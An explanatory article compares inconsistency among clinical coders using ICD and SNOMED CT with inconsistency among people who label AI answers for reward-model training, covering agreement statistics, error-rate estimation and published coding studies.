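# Disagreement among clinical coders and what it implies for human feedback in AI training

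## Clinical coding, human feedback and the question that links them

In clinical coding, trained coders translate the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's medical record into standard codes. Hospitals and governments use the codes to count diseases, plan services and calculate payments, and researchers use them to track illnesses across populations. They all assume that the same illness gets the same code, whoever codes it. NHS England's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* (2024), the rulebook for coders in England's National Health Service (NHS), treats this uniformity as essential for comparable data.

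Researchers can test the assumption by having several coders work independently on the same record and comparing the results. AI developers have a related problem. They ask people to compare a model's answers and use the judgments as training data, and those people disagree too. Clinical coding is a useful comparison because its vocabulary and most of its rules are written down.

### One discharge note in ICD

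The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains, sorts every case into one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose that a coder in an English hospital opens this invented discharge note:

> Woman, 34. Emergency admission with pain in the right lower abdomen. Diagnosis: acute appendicitis. Emergency laparoscopic appendectomy the same evening, no complications. Broke left wrist at age nine. Home on day two.

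A laparoscopic appendectomy is the removal of the appendix by keyhole surgery. NHS England divides the coder's work into four steps. The coder first identifies the lead term, which is the word to look up, and its modifiers. In this case the lead term is "appendicitis" and the modifier is "acute". The coder then finds the lead term in the Alphabetical Index, one of the three volumes of ICD-10, takes a tentative code from it, and checks that code against the Tabular List, where notes under the categories list what each one includes and excludes. For the note about the woman, the coder arrives at K35.8, "Acute appendicitis, other and unspecified". The same category has separate codes for appendicitis with peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, but nothing in the note suggests peritonitis.

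Most of the note produces no diagnosis code. Coders leave out the pain because it is a symptom of the appendicitis. They also leave out the wrist, which healed long ago, because old problems are coded only when they affect the present care. The operation gets a code from OPCS, a separate British classification of procedures.

If the woman had had several conditions, the coder would also have had to list the main condition treated or investigated first. NHS England gives the example of a patient with a leg ulcer and cellulitis, a skin infection. Cellulitis comes first if the doctors treat it with intravenous antibiotics, but the ulcer comes first if they cut away dead tissue from it. Both cases use the same two codes, so coders can agree on every code and still submit different records. They can also differ over completeness, when one lists a condition that another thinks irrelevant.

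Real records are longer than this one. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that imitates the four steps. It reports that the American version of ICD-10 has more than 70,000 codes and 115 pages of official guidelines, and that a professional coder needs about half an hour for an average inpatient case. Looking up a word is often not enough to find the right code. "Sepsis" occurs 39 times, in several chapters; sepsis from anthrax is A22.7, while sepsis after a medical procedure leads to T81.44.

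### The same note in SNOMED CT

ICD is a classification, which WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* defines as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories" used to aggregate data for a specific purpose. This means that every case has a place, and only one. A finite list of diseases needs leftover categories to cover every case, so ICD has "other" categories for conditions that are specified but have no code of their own, and "unspecified" categories for records that lack the detail. In ICD-10 these usually end in .8 and .9. K35.8 covers both other and unspecified acute appendicitis, so a reader cannot tell from the code whether the doctor described an unusual appendicitis or recorded little detail.

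Each disease must have a single place in the classification, and medical facts alone do not always determine which. Cancer of the oesophagus, for example, is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system, and its place depends on what WHO calls "international agreement and legacy". WHO also weighs how common a condition is and how many categories countries can reasonably report. Coders therefore need to know where the classification puts a disease as well as what the disease is.

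A terminology, by contrast, is a store of fine-grained concepts from which a user picks those that describe the patient. It has no leftover categories, so a user can report only what the terminology already contains. SNOMED CT, the largest in medicine, has more than 300,000 concepts. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* describes three components. Concepts represent clinical meanings, and each has its own number. Descriptions give concepts human-readable names, often several synonyms for one concept. Relationships link concepts, for example by recording that bacterial pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, which is a kind of infectious lung disease. A concept may have several parents, so oesophageal cancer can be both a kind of cancer and a kind of digestive disease. Many concepts also have logical definitions, built from these relationships, that a computer can process.

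In SNOMED CT the invented note yields a concept for acute appendicitis and, for the operation, the ready-made concept 174041007, "laparoscopic emergency appendectomy". There is another way to record the same operation. The user can take the more general concept "laparoscopic appendectomy" and add the urgency:

`6025007 |laparoscopic appendectomy| : 260870009 |priority| = 25876001 |emergency|`

The colon introduces a refinement, and the equals sign gives the attribute "priority" the value "emergency". This is post-coordination, which means building a meaning from several codes instead of picking one ready-made code. It is most useful where no ready-made code exists. For example, SNOMED International explains that a user can build intolerance to histamine from "intolerance to substance", "associated with" and "histamine". ICD has also moved towards post-coordination. In ICD-11, its latest revision,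 a coder can join main codes to each other or attach extension codes for details such as anatomy.

Post-coordination makes disagreements harder to count. One person may record the operation with the single code and another with the three-part expression. The strings differ, but a computer can work out from the logical definitions that they mean the same thing. A third person may write only "laparoscopic appendectomy", which is true but less specific. Such differences in granularity are neither full agreement nor contradiction.

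In practice, a doctor often enters the SNOMED CT concept during or after treatment, and software then proposes an ICD code for a clinical coder to check. The two systems describe the same patient at different stages, and their users often have different training.

### How human feedback trains a reward model

Human feedback lets an AI developer improve a chatbot's answers without writing down what "better" means. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person reads both and records which is better. The developer collects many of these records, which are called preference labels.

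The labels then train a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a request and one answer, and returns a single number, the score. Nobody tells it what the right score is. It has to find scores that would explain people's choices, and for that it needs a rule connecting scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for comparisons in pairs. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores,

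P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. The probability is one half when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A scores one point higher, 0.88 at two points higher, and 0.95 at three. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training adjusts the model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model scores A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13 for a label favouring A and 2.13 for a label favouring B. Labels that contradict the model's current scores therefore change those scores much more than labels that confirm them.

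Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 prefer A. The difference between the two scores that fits best is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85, whatever caused the split. It would be the same if everybody thought A was better but 30 people pressed the wrong button, or if those 30 had good reasons to prefer B.

Finally, the developer uses the scores to train the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats this field as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty. The learning system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Here the action is an answer and the reward is its score. The chatbot therefore learns to pursue whatever the reward model has learned from the labels, including any errors.

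### What coders and raters have in common

Clinical coders have definitions, an index, rules and training, all of which exist partly to make them choose the same codes. SNOMED International requires the meaning of new content to be reproducible, so "multiple people" must understand a concept in the same way. NHS England says it has its own rulebook partly because WHO's guidance leaves options open in some areas, which can lead coders to interpret the classification differently. If coders still disagree about what to record from a medical note, how much disagreement should we expect among people asked which of two AI answers is "more helpful"?

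A coder chooses among thousands of codes to report what a doctor has written, and can ask the doctor when the record is unclear, whereas a person comparing answers usually has two options and judges their quality for a user they cannot ask. Two people who guess will also agree half the time when there are two options and almost never when there are thousands, so researchers often use statistics such as kappa and alpha that subtract the agreement expected by chance.

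A bare rate of disagreement leaves out the cause, and three causes need separate names because they call for different remedies.

A slip is an error that the person would correct on a second look. Suppose the surgeon's report on the appendectomy mentions peritonitis on its second page, but a coder in a hurry misses the line and writes K35.8 instead of a code for appendicitis with peritonitis. Similarly, a person giving feedback might prefer the more fluent of two answers and overlook an addition error in it. Both would change their choice if they were shown the line or the sum. More time or a second reader helps with slips.

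A guideline gap is a case in which the written rules do not settle which of several answers to choose. The English rule on unconfirmed diagnoses closes one gap but leaves others. If a doctor treats a patient for "probable" appendicitis, and the coder cannot reach the consultant to clarify, the coder records appendicitis. If the doctor has written "abdominal pain – likely appendicitis", the coder records the pain, R10.4. "Probable" and "likely" mean almost the same in ordinary English, but the rule treats them differently. NHS England warns that its list of such words is "not exhaustive". The list does not cover a note that reads "abdominal pain, in keeping with appendicitis", so one coder may record appendicitis and another the pain. Hospitals fill some of these gaps themselves. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024) provides for local agreements on how to code a diagnosis or procedure where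 no national guidance exists. Another hospital may decide differently, and coders at the two hospitals will then produce different data even though they all follow their instructions.

Instructions for human feedback have the same sort of gap. They may tell raters to reward completeness and penalise factual errors without ranking the two. Raters may then disagree about whether an answer that covers everything but gets one date wrong is better than an answer that has no errors but omits half of what the user asked for. Adding a sentence saying which matters more would make their labels consistent.

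Ambiguity is harder to remove. It arises when careful, competent people can defend different answers because the text or the concept leaves the matter open. The case of the patient with the leg ulcer and cellulitis would be ambiguous if the doctors had treated both conditions on the same day, with equal effort, and the record gave neither more weight. The coders would know the rule that the main condition treated comes first, but the record would not show which condition that was. The same problem occurs in feedback when a user asks only, "How do vaccines work?" and one answer would suit a ten-year-old and the other a nursing student. A person could prefer either answer without making a mistake. A further rule, such as always favouring the shorter answer, could make everyone choose alike, but they still would not know what this user wanted.

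The three are not always clearly distinct, and the codes or labels alone seldom show which one caused a disagreement. If one coder assigns K35.8 and another assigns R10.4, the cause could be a missed line, a missing rule or an unclear record. To find out, someone has to return to the record and ask each coder for reasons. Even then, a changed answer does not prove that the original was a slip, because people also change their minds about ambiguous cases.

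## What agreement figures measure and when they show a shared concept

The simplest measure of consistency is exact-match agreement, the share of items to which two people gave the same code or label. It can be high even when they agree on few of the cases that matter.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 records and decide whether each patient had a certain complication. Both say yes on 5 records and no on 85. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder alone in saying yes on 5. Their agreement is 90%. But each coder said yes only 10 times, and two people who each assigned 10 yeses and 90 noes at random would have an expected agreement of 82%. The probability that both would say yes on a given record is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that both would say no is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

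Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low kappa fits the records, since at least one coder found the complication in 15 of them and both found it in only 5. If each coder had said yes half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a more extreme case, in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance alone then produces 90.5% agreement, so two coders who agree on 90% of items have done worse than chance.

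Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people by counting agreeing pairs and pooling everyone's labels to work out the expected agreement. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha comes to 0.45 for the two coders, almost the same as kappa. It can also handle missing labels and partial disagreement. A researcher could count "laparoscopic appendectomy" without the word "emergency" as half a disagreement and a code for a different operation as a whole one. Artstein and Poesio warn that the same labels give different alphas depending on how partial disagreements are weighted. These statistics are often reported with verbal scales. Landis and Koch's popular 1977 scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but they offered no evidence for the boundaries.

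Chance matters much less when coders choose among thousands of codes. If the most common code accounts for a tenth of the records and the others are all rare, expected agreement is about 1%, and an exact-match agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.70. This kappa overstates agreement beyond chance a little, because coders don't guess among all the codes. Two coders who can't decide between K35.8 (appendicitis) and R10.4 (abdominal pain) and pick at random will match half the time. Kappa doesn't remove these chance matches, because its baseline comes from how often each code occurs overall.

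### From agreement to individual error

People who use the data usually want to know how often a single coder is wrong. Agreement gives an answer only under strong assumptions. Suppose that every item has one right answer and there are two options. Each person errs at the same rate e, and one person's errors are independent of the other's. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

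agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 77% therefore implies that each person is wrong on about 13% of items, and agreement of 65% implies about 23%. The equation has a second solution in which people are wrong most of the time, which a researcher has to rule out with other evidence. When coders choose from thousands of codes, two who are both wrong will seldom choose the same wrong code, so agreement is about (1 − e)². Agreement of 64% then means that each coder miscodes about 20% of records.

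Each assumption can fail. If the two people differ in skill, 77% also fits one who never errs and one who errs on 23% of items. The independence assumption is more likely to fail. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into parts that come from the item, from the person's lasting tendencies and from passing circumstances such as fatigue. An item with a blurred image or a misleading summary confuses many people at once, and if they make the same error, it counts as agreement. Coders who learned the same mistaken rule could also agree on everything and still be wrong. If 10% of records mislead every coder in the same way and coders err independently on the rest, 77% agreement goes with an error rate of about 24%, nearly double what the formula gives.

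### Two worlds with the same agreement

The calculation also depends on each item having one right answer. Without that assumption, the same agreement figure can describe two very different groups.

Random slips and stable differences between people can produce the same 80% agreement. In the first case, everyone has the same concept, but each person slips at random on about 11% of items. By the formula for two options, two people then agree on 80%. In the second case, nobody slips. Everyone gives the same answer on 60% of items, and on the other 40%, half the people always give one answer and half always give the other. Two people picked at random agree on all of the 60% and on half of the 40%, which adds up to 80%. If both options are equally common overall, kappa is 0.60 in both cases.

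Adding more people would help if the disagreements were slips, because a majority vote among five would then be right on about 99% of items. If the disagreements came from stable differences between people, the majority on a contested item would depend on which five the researcher had recruited.

Asking the same person twice helps show whether disagreement comes from slips or from stable differences between people, provided that enough time has passed for the person to forget the first answer. If all the disagreement comes from slips, a person's two answers differ as often as two people's answers do, so self-agreement is 80%, the same as agreement between people. If it all comes from stable differences, self-agreement is 100%. Real groups fall between the two, and the further self-agreement rises above agreement with other people, the more of the disagreement is stable.

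A very large panel is a partial substitute. With 100 people per item, slips would produce a split of roughly 89 to 11 on every item, while stable differences would produce some unanimous items and some even splits. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset in which 100 people per item had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and trained language models on labels from smaller samples of these people. About 10 people per item were enough for a model to come close to the overall distribution of answers, but it took 20 to 50 for the model to learn which items divided people. Most such datasets have three to five labels per item. Even with 100 people answering once each, an even split could come from two groups with stable, opposing answers or from people who would each choose at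 random every time they were asked.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of variation in professional judgment. Level noise is a steady difference between people across all cases, as when one coder records complications more readily than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, even if they say yes equally often on average. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments over time. Disagreement caused only by slips is occasion noise, while disagreement caused only by stable differences between two camps is pattern noise if neither camp says yes more often overall. A study can separate the two only if the same people judge the same cases more than once. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed grades that physicians gave to AI answers. Each physician had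 graded a given case only once, so the analysis had to leave pattern and occasion noise together in one remainder.

The kinds of noise do not correspond exactly to slips, guideline gaps and ambiguity. A coder who misremembers a rule will repeat the error every time, which looks like a stable difference of opinion. A change of mind about an ambiguous record looks like occasion noise. High self-agreement is therefore good evidence against slips, but it does not show that both sides of a disagreement are right.

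### Estimating error rates without known answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the data used in that paper, in which five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

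The method works because three people provide information that two cannot. With two fallible observers, as *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains, agreement does not determine the error rate of either. Suppose that there are two options and that each person errs equally often in both directions. The agreement between persons A and B then obeys

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

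which is one equation with two unknowns. A third person, C, brings the total to three equations and three unknowns. If A and B agree on 82% of items and each agrees with C on 66%, the only error rates better than chance that fit are 10% for A, 10% for B and 30% for C. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a more general result for two options. Three or more informative people are enough, even if each errs more often in one direction, as long as their errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

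Dawid and Skene also allowed for more than two categories. Each person has a table that gives, for every true category, the probability of each label the person might assign. An anaesthetist's table might show frequent confusion between grades 2 and 3 but none between 1 and 4. The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how common each category is and how often each person departs from the guesses, which fills in the tables.
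3. For each item, work out how probable every possible true label is, given the tables and the labels people assigned.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes the third step as a product. The probability that the true label is k is proportional to how common k is, multiplied by each person's probability of giving the label they gave if k were true. Suppose the true answer is yes for 20% of the records that coders A, B and C label. On one record, A and C say yes and B says no. The product for yes is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0126, and for no it is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0216. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a 37% probability of yes, even though two of the three coders said yes. A's and B's answers cancel out because the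 two are equally reliable, and C is not reliable enough to outweigh the rarity of the complication. In the next round, the record counts as 0.37 of a yes and 0.63 of a no.

This is an improvement on majority voting if each item has a true label. Suppose instead that five coders differ in stable ways, with three in one camp and two in the other. In the tables that best explain their labels, the three make no errors and the two err on 40% of records. If the researcher had recruited two from the first camp and three from the second, the tables would assign the errors to the first camp, though no coder has slipped in either case. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among labellers, makes the general point that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable people rather than ambiguous items.

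An extension called GLAD adds a difficulty for each item. The probability of a correct label is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to ability × ease instead of a score difference. An item with an ease of zero gives everyone a 50% chance of being correct, so GLAD can attribute an even split to the item. However, it still assumes that the item has one true label and that people are guessing, although members of settled camps would give the same answers again. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead gives each subpopulation its own true label. As two groups disagreed on more items, the older models became less accurate about the minority's labels while remaining accurate about the majority's. But NUTMEG can only be used if each person's group is known in advance. Researchers may know people's age or nationality, but they are less likely to know which coders have read the same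 rule differently.

Repeated ratings by one person create a similar problem. The model treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings of a patient as three independent pieces of evidence. If that doctor had a settled but unusual view of the patient, the same opinion would count three times.

### When the same label shows the same concept

Artstein and Poesio write that if coders consistently produce similar results, researchers can infer that the coders understand the guidelines similarly and will keep using them consistently. The prediction about future cases is the riskier inference. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that this is the same procedure as before. The pupil's earlier answers fitted both the teacher's rule and a different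 one.

Two clinical coders can easily agree for different reasons. One may record appendicitis for "probable appendicitis" because the English rule lists the word "probable". Another may do so because the word seems to mean that the doctor has made up their mind. They will agree on every note that contains "probable" but may disagree on the first one that contains "in keeping with appendicitis".

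W. V. O. Quine made a more radical argument in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and whenever one is present so is the other. Quine held that no amount of observed behaviour would settle the translation, because the linguist could always make either choice fit by changing how other words are translated. This hardly matters for medical statistics, because two coders whose concepts never lead to different codes produce the same counts. The danger is that two coders' concepts differ in a way that has not yet affected their codes but could do so on the next record.

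*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes divergence, a difference in people's judgments, from misalignment, a difference in how they represent the thing they are judging. Early Earth-centred and Sun-centred models of the solar system predicted nearly the same planetary positions, so two astronomers could have agreed on almost every prediction while disagreeing about how the planets were arranged. A few observations, such as the cycles of Venus, separated the models. Similarly, a random sample of clinical records will consist mostly of easy cases, on which several different concepts lead to the same code, so high agreement on it is weak evidence that the coders share a concept. Borderline records chosen to separate the likely interpretations are a better test, although agreement on them will be lower than in daily work.

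A standard for shared concepts can also be too strict. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on experts who could. Clinical coders rely on doctors in much the same way, and can code "appendicitis" correctly without a surgeon's understanding of it. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, go further, arguing that successful communication does not require shared concepts at all, only concepts that do not conflict. This is plausible for conversation, where people can notice a misunderstanding and repair it. But a researcher who finds K35.8 in a database years later usually cannot ask the coder what they meant by it, so codes need more uniformity than conversation does.

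### A measurement among people without training

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) examines how much people's concepts differ before anyone has trained them. Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person received one target and 36 pairs drawn from the other nine animals or politicians, and chose which member of each pair was more similar to the target. For example, they might choose whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every pair appeared twice, and each time the participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

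People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to slips on about 6% of answers under the formula for two options. If everyone had shared one concept of each target, two different people would also have matched 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the targets. These figures cannot all be exact-match rates, because if a share p of a large group chooses one of two options, two members match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 50% may be on a different scale from the 88%, so the difference between them may not be meaningful.

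Their cluster analysis is stronger evidence, because it allows for people answering inconsistently. It groups people with similar answers and adds a group only when the answers differ by more than the measured inconsistency would explain. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Self-agreement was 86%, and the number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

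These numbers do not show that people would disagree about which birds are finches, because two people can sort birds identically and still differ over whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Few people have had reason to consider that question. Both answers also came from the same session, so some people may have remembered their first choice. Unlike clinical coders, the participants had no written rules or training, so the results are best read as a sign of how much people's understanding of ordinary words varies when nobody has tried to standardize it.

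The participants were mostly unaware of this variation. They expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%, and gave higher estimates only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. People who believe that most others would give the same answer have little reason to report that a question is ambiguous or ask for a rule. If coders and raters are like these participants, researchers cannot rely on them to point out ambiguous items and will have to find those items by comparing answers.

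## Experiments in which several coders code the same material

Researchers have compared coders' answers on material ranging from single phrases to whole patient records. Two coders gave the same code about 80% of the time in some experiments and less than half the time in others. Much of this difference comes from the tasks the coders were given.

### Phrases and questions in SNOMED CT

*Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, 2007) reports an experiment with three companies that sell coding services. Each company received the same 319 questions, with their answers, from the data forms of 15 studies of rare diseases. It coded the core concept of every question in SNOMED CT, using post-coordination where it saw fit, and rated how certain it was and how precise its coding was. Andrews and colleagues calculated alpha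 for the codes and for both ratings, and found no significant agreement. Because the companies did not agree about which codings were certain, a researcher could not have relied on their certainty ratings to identify the difficult questions.

Osborne, Neu and colleagues (2018), in *CUILESS2016*, report the raw agreement from that experiment. All three companies chose the same core concept for 33% of the questions, and the two most similar companies did so for 44%. This count was lenient because it ignored any further codes that the companies had added to the core concept. In a follow-up, *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) found that the complete codings of the two closest companies were logically equivalent for 33% of the questions.

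Agreement among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two. If each coder independently makes errors 20% of the time, two coders will agree on 64% of items and three on only about 51%. The 44% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with experiments that used two coders, although it slightly overstates the companies' agreement because it comes from the pair that agreed most. Osborne and colleagues suggest that the unusual material may partly explain the low figures. For example, a research form might ask whether a participant has had a seizure in the past month, and one coder could take "seizure" as the core concept while another takes "history of seizure".

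Physicians did somewhat better with published case reports. In *Reliability of SNOMED-CT Coding by Three Physicians Using Two Terminology Browsers* (Chiang and colleagues, 2006), three physicians coded 242 concepts from five cases of eye disease. They used one browser, a program for searching SNOMED CT, and repeated the task nine months later with another. All three chose the same code for 44% of the concepts with one browser and 53% with the other. A physician's own two codes for the same concept differed up to 55% of the time.

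Stable differences between the physicians cannot explain this inconsistency. But the browser had changed as well as the date, and a different browser can put different candidates at the top of the list, so the experiment cannot show how much of the inconsistency came from the physicians rather than the software.

Osborne and colleagues experimented with phrases for which earlier coders had found no suitable single concept. Two members of the team both coded the same 1,929 phrases from hospital discharge summaries, and could combine as many concepts as they needed. They chose identical codes for 52% of the phrases. Only about one phrase in eight received more than one code, so the need to combine codes cannot explain most of the disagreement.

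To give credit for near misses, the team took the concepts that each person had chosen for a phrase, together with all the more general concepts above them in SNOMED CT, and calculated

overlap = (concepts in both people's sets) / (concepts in either person's set)

The average overlap was 78%. This measure depends on the structure of SNOMED CT, which can place concepts with close meanings far apart. For the phrase "redness", one person chose "erythema", the medical word for redness of the skin, and the other chose "redness", which gave an overlap of only 22%. For "rightward shift", both chose "midline shift of brain" but one added "to the right", which gave an overlap of 64%.

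Agreement was higher in a recent experiment with ordinary diagnoses. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists (specialists in joint disease) coded the diagnosis lists from outpatient letters at an English hospital line by line. Both had a set of written guidelines, and only their codes for diagnoses and other clinical findings counted. They gave identical codes for 73% of the lines. They matched on 82% of the lines where each used a single code, but on only 8% of those where at least one used several, as a line such as "anxiety and depression" requires.

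The way the team sorted the lines exaggerates this contrast. If one doctor used two codes for a line and the other used one, the line went into the second group, where it could not count as a match. The second group was also small, about one-seventh the size of the first.

Most of the differences were minor. For 95% of the lines, the two doctors' codes were on average no more than three steps apart in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. A panel of clinicians rated 98% of the doctors' codes as good or acceptable, but the panel included both doctors and saw their codes while judging. Even a short distance can matter. The panel rejected "disorder of colon" as too broad a code for "mild colitis", although it was only one step from the right concept.

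Coders can disagree even when the item they are coding is itself a category from another coding system. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (2007), two coders looked for the SNOMED CT concept that best matched each of 972 categories, and they chose the same concept for 77% of them. One coder rated 85% of their own matches "completely concordant" and the other 88%, so for some categories each was probably satisfied with a different concept.

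In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System* (2019), two coders matched 187 nursing concepts to a classification of about 7,000 health interventions. Before discussing their choices, they agreed on only 47%, although they had far fewer options than SNOMED CT offers. The total number of codes probably matters less than how many look right for a given item. These coders, for example, had to distinguish counselling, advising, education and emotional support.

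### Whole records in ICD-10

In all of these experiments, someone had already picked out the phrases, whereas a hospital coder starts with a record and has to decide which conditions to code.

Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, studied coding in 12 French intensive care units, where physicians assign the codes. They selected 100 patient summaries of two or three pages each. For each patient, they compared the treating physician's codes with those of two senior physicians from other units, who had not seen the original codes. National guidelines proposed 662 codes for intensive care, and the outside physicians had trained in using them.

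The three physicians listed similar numbers of codes on average (4.1, 5.5 and 4.3 per patient), but often chose different ones. Only 18% of the codes were chosen by all three physicians, 30% were chosen by two, and 52% by just one. Kappa was 0.26.

This way of counting is harsher than exact match on a list of phrases, because every omission counts as a disagreement. Suppose three coders list five codes each. Four codes are the same on every list, and the fifth is different each time. Together the coders have listed seven different codes. All three chose four of them, or 57%, even though any two lists share 80% of their codes.

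Agreement on the main diagnosis was only somewhat better, although that diagnosis plays a central part in what French hospitals are paid. For 34 of the 100 patients, both outside physicians also listed the treating physician's main diagnosis. For 35 patients only one of them did, and for 31 neither did. Misset and colleagues ignored the order of codes when they compared lists, so the diagnosis presumably counted even if an outside physician did not list it first.

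The treating physicians knew their patients, so some of the differences may come from facts they left out of the summaries. That cannot explain why the two outside physicians differed from each other, since they read the same pages. Their kappa was 0.82 for coma but only 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common diagnosis in the sample. At least one of the three physicians coded some form of shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation, in 31 patients, but all three did so in only nine. A study that used the code to find patients with shock would have included quite different people depending on who did the coding.

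### Test statements in ICD-11

ICD-11 allows much more post-coordination than ICD-10, and among these experiments the largest test of post-coordination is a national pilot in China. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, describe an exam that coders took after two days of online training. The exam included 25 short case summaries and diagnostic statements to code, and coders at the hospital that ran the training had settled the right answers beforehand. For the analysis, Zhang and colleagues picked one participant at random from each of 58 hospitals.

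Alpha was 0.79. If each statement had its own right answer, two coders would agree by chance about 3% of the time, so this alpha means they gave the identical code or combination of codes about 80% of the time. Ignoring the order of codes within a combination raised alpha by less than 0.01.

The coders found the right stem code, which is the main code to which others can be attached, for 92.2% of the statements. They got the complete expression right for only 82.9%. The loss came almost entirely from statements that required post-coordination:

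| Statements | Right stem code | Right complete expression | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 without post-coordination | 93.7% | 91.4% | 0.85 |
| 18 requiring post-coordination | 91.6% | 79.1% | 0.76 |

The coders recognized the main condition almost equally well in both groups. They had difficulty completing the expression, and two-thirds of the post-coordination errors were omissions. One statement was "gastritis due to IgA vasculitis", which means inflammation of the stomach caused by inflammation of the small blood vessels. The correct answer was DA42.Y/4A44.92, with the stomach condition before the slash and its cause after it. Nine of the 58 coders wrote only DA42.Y.

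In another statement, a patient had mild dementia caused by late-onset Alzheimer's disease. ICD-11 has a code for this kind of dementia, but its rules require a separate code for Alzheimer's disease, which almost a third of the coders left out. The coders did worse on a case of hearing loss caused by a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. The exam instructions required them to record the harm, its cause and how the cause had led to the harm, and only 52% produced the right combination.

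If the coders' errors were independent, 80% agreement would imply that each coder was wrong about 11% of the time, but they were wrong 17% of the time. Their errors clustered on hard statements, with accuracy ranging from 15.5% on one statement to 100% on others. Some coders also made the same mistake, such as the nine who wrote only DA42.Y and therefore agreed with one another.

The exam result is at the upper end of what researchers have found for ICD-11. Zhang and colleagues cite two other studies in which accuracy was 72% and 74%.

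### The cost of detail

The effect of granularity is easiest to see when researchers measure agreement on the same choices twice, once using the full codes and once at a coarser level. Coders who agree on a full code also agree on its first three characters, so shortening the codes can never reduce exact-match agreement, though it may not increase it much.

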